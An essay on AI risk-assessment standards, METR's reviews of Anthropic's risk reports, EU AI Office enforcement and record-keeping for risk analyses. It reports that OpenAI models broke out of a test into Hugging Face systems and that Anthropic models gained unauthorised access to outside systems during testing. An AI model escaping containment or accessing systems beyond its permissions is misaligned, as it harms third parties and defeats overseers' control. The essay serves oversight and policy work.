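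Established companies can have an advantage with or without a standard. A prescribed set of tests costing $2 million would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion and 10% for one with sales of $20 million. Without a standard, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, every provider has to devise its own proof of adequacy. A large company can more easily pay specialists to do that too.

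The argument is therefore convincing against a permanent standard that names one technique and protects everyone who uses it, but much weaker against common reporting rules or a technique with an expiry date.

### The argument for early standardisation

Supporters of a common standard can reply that without one, companies will grade themselves leniently, and that a standard would provide a better measure.

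There is good evidence that companies assess themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to the company's own thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the latest version drops a commitment to slow down or stop, even if competitors do not, when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may have good reasons to move a threshold, but outsiders cannot easily check those reasons when the company also runs the tests and decides whether it has passed.

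The evidence that companies are lenient is more mixed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing unintended goals) from "very low" to "low". It also raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). A company that only wanted to look good would not have raised either rating. But readers have no common scale for comparing Anthropic's "low" with another company's.

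The claim that a standard would provide a better measure is the weakest part of the argument. If the standard specified an invalid technique, companies' results would be comparable but wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is not yet ready even to discuss safety standards for loss of control over AI. Experts lack a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. Companies' claims are also too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

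Cotra, who works with METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone concentrates on verifying claims. Competitors could then copy measures that work, independent scientists could join the discussion, and readers could judge the investigators' work. This does not help a regulator decide what to do about a model due for release next month. But Cotra expects the industry to eventually need shared, uniformly enforced technical standards. Common reporting rules would make the evidence for those standards easier to compare.

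A regulator can also standardise some practices without choosing an estimation technique. For example, a standard could now require companies to list systematically the ways people could misuse their systems. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not do this. They distinguish such problems, where experts agree but companies do not follow through, from those on which experts lack consensus.

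### How METR judged a risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a detailed example of outside review without an accepted technique. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's review.

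#### Anthropic's argument

The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case and rests on eight claims. One is that undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Another claim is that the company has considered the important threats. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

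Phrases like these can hide large disagreements unless a company gives them numerical meanings. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the probability that undiscovered misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is

0.05 × 0.4 = 2%.

If the phrases mean 1% and 80%, it is

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Two readers could accept both claims and still disagree tenfold about the risk.

#### METR's verdict

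In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

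A conclusion can be correct even if the evidence offered for it is poor, so METR could agree with the rating and still criticise the report. METR's doubt about detection is the more serious criticism. Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that the risk is low, and a company's method gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the method also gives that answer 10% of the time when the risk is high, a result of "low" raises the regulator's confidence to 97%. If it gives that answer 70% of the time when the risk is high, confidence rises only to 84%.

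METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic may also not hold for later models. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage, the next model needs a new assessment.

#### What METR judged by

An earlier review shows METR's criteria in more detail. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The review had three main headings:

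- **Analytical rigour** concerns whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.
- **Adequacy of information** concerns whether a company presents its evidence accurately and in enough detail. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".
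- **Risk reduction recommendations** cover what the company should do next, such as running a larger survey and reporting earlier signs of progress.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

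These criteria apply to almost any technique, so they are useful when none has been accepted. But they leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement, so another competent reviewer might apply them to the same report and disagree with METR. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing two reviewers who work separately and publish their reasons.

#### Access and independence

The reviewers' access to information affected their conclusions. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The October review was lighter and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues thought, because of examples missing from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

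Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept their conclusions. The power to veto can still make reviewers cautious if they hope to be invited back.

The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement announced on 15 October that gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential information in some cases. It could do so for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the missing material was important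 to the findings. With extensive access to internal data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the whole arrangement inadequate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of METR's reviewers would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

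METR's blunt criticism in October is some evidence that its ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority still stands, because a reviewer who depends on a company's permission can lose access after an unwelcome finding. Legislators could solve this by requiring companies to grant access and having a public authority appoint the reviewers.

Reviewers can also make companies easier to compare by examining several of them through one process. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this in a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considered regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model release separately. These assessments would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.

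### What the EU AI Office has done since August 2026

A public authority with legal powers does not have to rely on access that can be revoked, and the EU now has one for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate such models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office uses these powers on the Commission's behalf.

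The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office had been very cooperative before enforcement began, but Mätzler thinks it now expects providers to have their documents ready. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

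These channels may help with a weakness that became obvious in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urging the Office to use its powers more actively.

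For now, the Office mostly has to let companies justify their own techniques, which works only if its staff can judge the justifications. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could read a 186-page risk report from every major provider but could not repeat much of the work behind those reports. They will need to test a few important claims themselves and rely on outside experts for others.

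The Commission is also publishing reports that interpret the Code of Practice. In October 2026, DG CNECT, the department that includes the AI Office, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The report analyses the wording, context and purpose of these rules, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist.

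Clear responsibilities make it easier to hold someone to account for choosing a risk-analysis technique, although Commitment 8 does not concern techniques themselves. If the person who owns a risk also chooses the technique and checks the result, nobody inside the company is in a good position to object. A similar report on the Code's requirements for model evaluations or risk modelling would help providers more directly, because the Code names no risk-modelling method.

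### A record that others can judge later

A company that has to choose a technique now may have to defend the choice years later, when researchers know more. Its best protection is a record from the time of the decision. For an invented analysis of cyberattacks, the record might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Alternatives considered | The company compared scenario-based estimation with a capability threshold, and chose the former because it needed to know how much each safeguard would help |
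| Assumptions | Attackers make 300 attempts a year, and defenders do not change their methods |
| Evidence | The version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts, and every test, including those that gave unwelcome results |
| Uncertainty | Expected damage is $27 million a year, with a plausible range of $8 million to $110 million, excluding entirely new kinds of attack |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the analysis, what they saw, whether the company could veto publication, and where they disagreed |
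| Triggers for revision | Six months pass, attempts exceed 500 a year, a new model does much better on the tests, or an incident occurs that the analysis did not anticipate |

The company should date each entry and choose the technique and the limit before it sees the result. Otherwise it could try three techniques and record only the most reassuring result. Bisconti and Galisai also propose that providers state which functions and interactions they have not yet tested, and when they will test them. An investigator could then tell which gaps the company knew about and which it had missed.

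Lawyers may advise companies against writing down their doubts, because an injured person could use them as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by treating an honest record as a reason for a lower fine. They should not do so if the company wrote down a serious doubt and then ignored it.

The triggers for a new evaluation need as much care as the original analysis. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers decide in advance which changes require one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why this is useful. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models reached the real internet, and in July it reported three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search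 had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. With a written trigger, such as any incident that the original search should have found, a company would not have to decide under pressure whether one missed case was enough to start again.
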